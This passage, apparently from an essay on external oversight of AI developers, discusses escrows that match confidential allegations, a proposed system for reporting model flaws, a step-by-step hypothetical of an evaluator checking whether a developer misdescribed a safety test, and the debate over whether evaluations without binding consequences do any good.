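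#### How often deposits would match

Ayres and Unkovic simulated an escrow at a university where each harasser had between one and four victims. They based their inputs on informal guesses from professors and students, so the results show how an escrow might behave, not how well it works in practice. With these inputs, the escrow raised a harasser's chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%.

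About 74% of allegations deposited in the escrow went unmatched. Even when a harasser had four victims, 64% of deposits went unmatched, because each of the other victims had only about a 14% chance of depositing an allegation. When the escrow required three allegations instead of two, 97% went unmatched, and investigations became slightly less likely than with no escrow.

An escrow can also make an investigation less likely by attracting people who would otherwise have complained openly. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, instead of 10%, the escrow reduced the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%. So escrow suits concerns that several people are likely to know about but would otherwise keep to themselves.

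Escrows for other purposes have had mixed results. One at Yale in 2004 let students name people they wanted to date and produced 856 matches from 5,143 entries. Nebraska ran one for legal settlements that revealed offers only if the two sides' figures overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled through it.

#### Matching fragments about an AI developer

Matching allegations against one named professor is fairly simple. Outsiders to an AI developer may instead hold different pieces of a story. An evaluator has heard that the team tested an earlier version, an investor has heard that managers rushed the release, and a cloud provider has found no sign of a large test in the relevant week. An agent could match them as follows:

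1. Each depositor names the developer, the model and the public claim in doubt, and explains how they know. They describe their source in a part that only the agent reads.
2. Software finds deposits about the same model and claim.
3. A person with technical knowledge decides whether the deposits bear on the same fact and come from different sources.
4. If they do, the agent tells whichever depositor can best check the record, or sends the deposits to a recipient that everyone approved in advance.

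The third step is the hardest. It matters because several reports are much stronger than one only if they come from different sources, as the earlier calculation showed. The agent should also accept evidence against the claim.

Ayres and Unkovic also discuss the problem of matching allegations that differ greatly in seriousness. If the agent matches a report of a threat to a student's grades with a complaint about inappropriate jokes, the student who reported the threat could end up almost as exposed as if she had complained alone. An AI escrow could make the same mistake by matching a report of a concealed danger with a report of a mislabelled chart.

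One suggestion is that an escrow could hold suspicions as well as allegations, which would suit outsiders who doubt what they have heard. But very few outsiders know much about any one AI developer, so they would have to use the escrow routinely for their deposits to be matched. If four people had heard a concern and one deposited it, that deposit would go unmatched 64% of the time if each of the others had a 14% chance of depositing, but only about 12% of the time if each had a 50% chance.

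Evaluators' contracts would have to permit deposits, since giving confidential information to an escrow agent may count as disclosure. Two people could agree to deposit the same false story. A developer might also release a model while a sound concern is still waiting for a match, so each deposit should have a date on which the depositor reconsiders whether to act alone. Anyone who can settle a concern now by requesting a record should do that instead of putting it in escrow.

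### Reporting flaws and reporting conduct

A researcher who finds that a model gives out dangerous instructions may not know which companies to tell, and may worry about a lawsuit or losing their account. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting such flaws. Whoever finds a flaw would explain it, and how to reproduce it, on a standard form. Developers would accept reports under published rules and protect people who act in good faith, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

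The proposal borrows from software security, where companies have long accepted reports of flaws from outsiders. Charnock and colleagues note that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their policies as authorised and promise not to sue over it. A shared system might also have alerted all four affected developers to Irregular's faulty tests at the same time.

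The system suits flaws because other people can reproduce them. A researcher can send the developer a prompt that makes the model misbehave, and the developer can test it without knowing who found it. The developer usually wants to fix the problem, and it makes sense to keep the details private until the fix is in place.

Concerns about a company's conduct need different handling from reports of technical flaws. Nobody else can confirm a manager's instruction to leave out a result by reproducing it, and the developer may be able to work out who complained. Time to respond, which protects users when the developer has a flaw to repair, may let somebody alter the records of alleged misconduct. A report about conduct should therefore go to someone independent of the people it accuses.

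A concern about a developer's conduct sometimes points to a possible flaw in its model. For example, if an employee raises a concern about a missing cyberattack test, an evaluator can run the test itself. If the evaluator finds that the model is dangerous, it can report that as a flaw without mentioning the employee.

Making it easier to report concerns could bring in many trivial reports, which developers would have to sort. If reports stay private until the problem is fixed, a developer could keep them private indefinitely by never finishing the fix, so researchers need a date after which they may publish.

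### The misdescribed safety test, step by step

Suppose the embedded evaluator in the hypothetical case has adopted these procedures, and its agreement with the developer gives it a right to see test records. On Monday, an employee tells one of the evaluator's staff that the team never ran the cyberattack test on the final model.

The staff member tells the owner that day. The owner records the claim without the employee's name and classes it as serious and easy to check. To settle it, the owner needs to compare the model identifier in the test's run log with the one for the released model.

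On Tuesday the owner asks for the run logs of every test in the system card, due within five working days. If a log shows a valid test of the final version, the owner closes the concern. Nobody has accused anyone or shared the employee's name outside the conversation.

If the log shows only the earlier version, the evaluator tells the senior safety employee and asks the developer to correct the card and run the test. The evaluator says in its own report whether the developer has done so. If it suspects that someone has altered the log, it can run the test on both versions and see which result is closer to the published figure. This comparison won't help much if the two versions perform almost identically.

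If the developer refuses to supply the logs, the evaluator asks for a specific reason and offers to accept a copy showing only the dates and identifiers. It can also ask for an attestation, though it wouldn't treat one as verification. If nothing has arrived after the five days, the request goes to the senior safety employee, who has another five days before it goes to the board's oversight committee.

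If the committee didn't obtain the logs either, the evaluator would publish its report without vouching for the test results and state that it had requested the logs but not received them. It would report the concern to a government body only if the case met the threshold in the agreement or the law allowed or required it. The evaluator could run its own version of the test during this process, so that a dispute over documents didn't leave a dangerous model unexamined.

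The investor and the cloud provider have less access than the evaluator, but they don't have to wait for it to act. The investor can make its next payment conditional on an independent auditor seeing the logs, and the cloud provider can deposit what it knows in an escrow if its contract allows. Both should assume the evaluator hasn't heard about the concern unless they learn otherwise.

The timetable is only an example, and it would be too slow if the developer planned to release the model on Thursday. In that case the owner should go to the senior safety employee straight away and ask for the logs before the release.

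### Do evaluations matter without binding consequences?

Some people who worry about AI think that outside evaluations do little good. They say that finding a dangerous ability changes nothing unless somebody then has to restrict the model, and they know of no model that an external evaluation has blocked or delayed. They also argue that evaluations make outsiders prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe, and that the developer can use its relationship with evaluators as publicity. These sceptics would rather spend the money that goes to evaluations on campaigning for binding rules.

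The evaluator in the example could follow every step and the developer could still release the model, which is the most serious weakness of these procedures.

Defenders of evaluations reply that binding rules need people who can apply them, so a government can require audits more easily if auditors and methods already exist. Illinois' SB 315 now requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. These rules answer the objection that evaluations have no legal role, but requiring an audit is a much weaker measure than making developers stop when the results are bad.

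Developers also act on some findings without a legal order. Anthropic quickly fixed its monitoring bug, and OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. Those changes were probably a small burden compared with delaying a major model, so they don't show what a developer would do when more was at stake. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, cut their pollution the most.

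Customers and investors can penalise a developer for lacking a favourable audit opinion before legislators do. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for uses such as health and defence, and that they clarify what insurance frontier developers need. A lender could also make a loan depend on a certain level of assurance. If an evaluator then withheld its opinion, the developer would lose a contract or a payment, which is more leverage than most evaluators have now.

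It is unclear whether evaluations take money and attention from campaigns for stricter laws, as the sceptics fear, or help those campaigns by showing what developers get wrong. An evaluator can at least avoid appearing to endorse a developer that ignores it. Before starting work, it can insist on the right to announce that it has quit or declined to give an opinion, and to say whether the developer refused it access.
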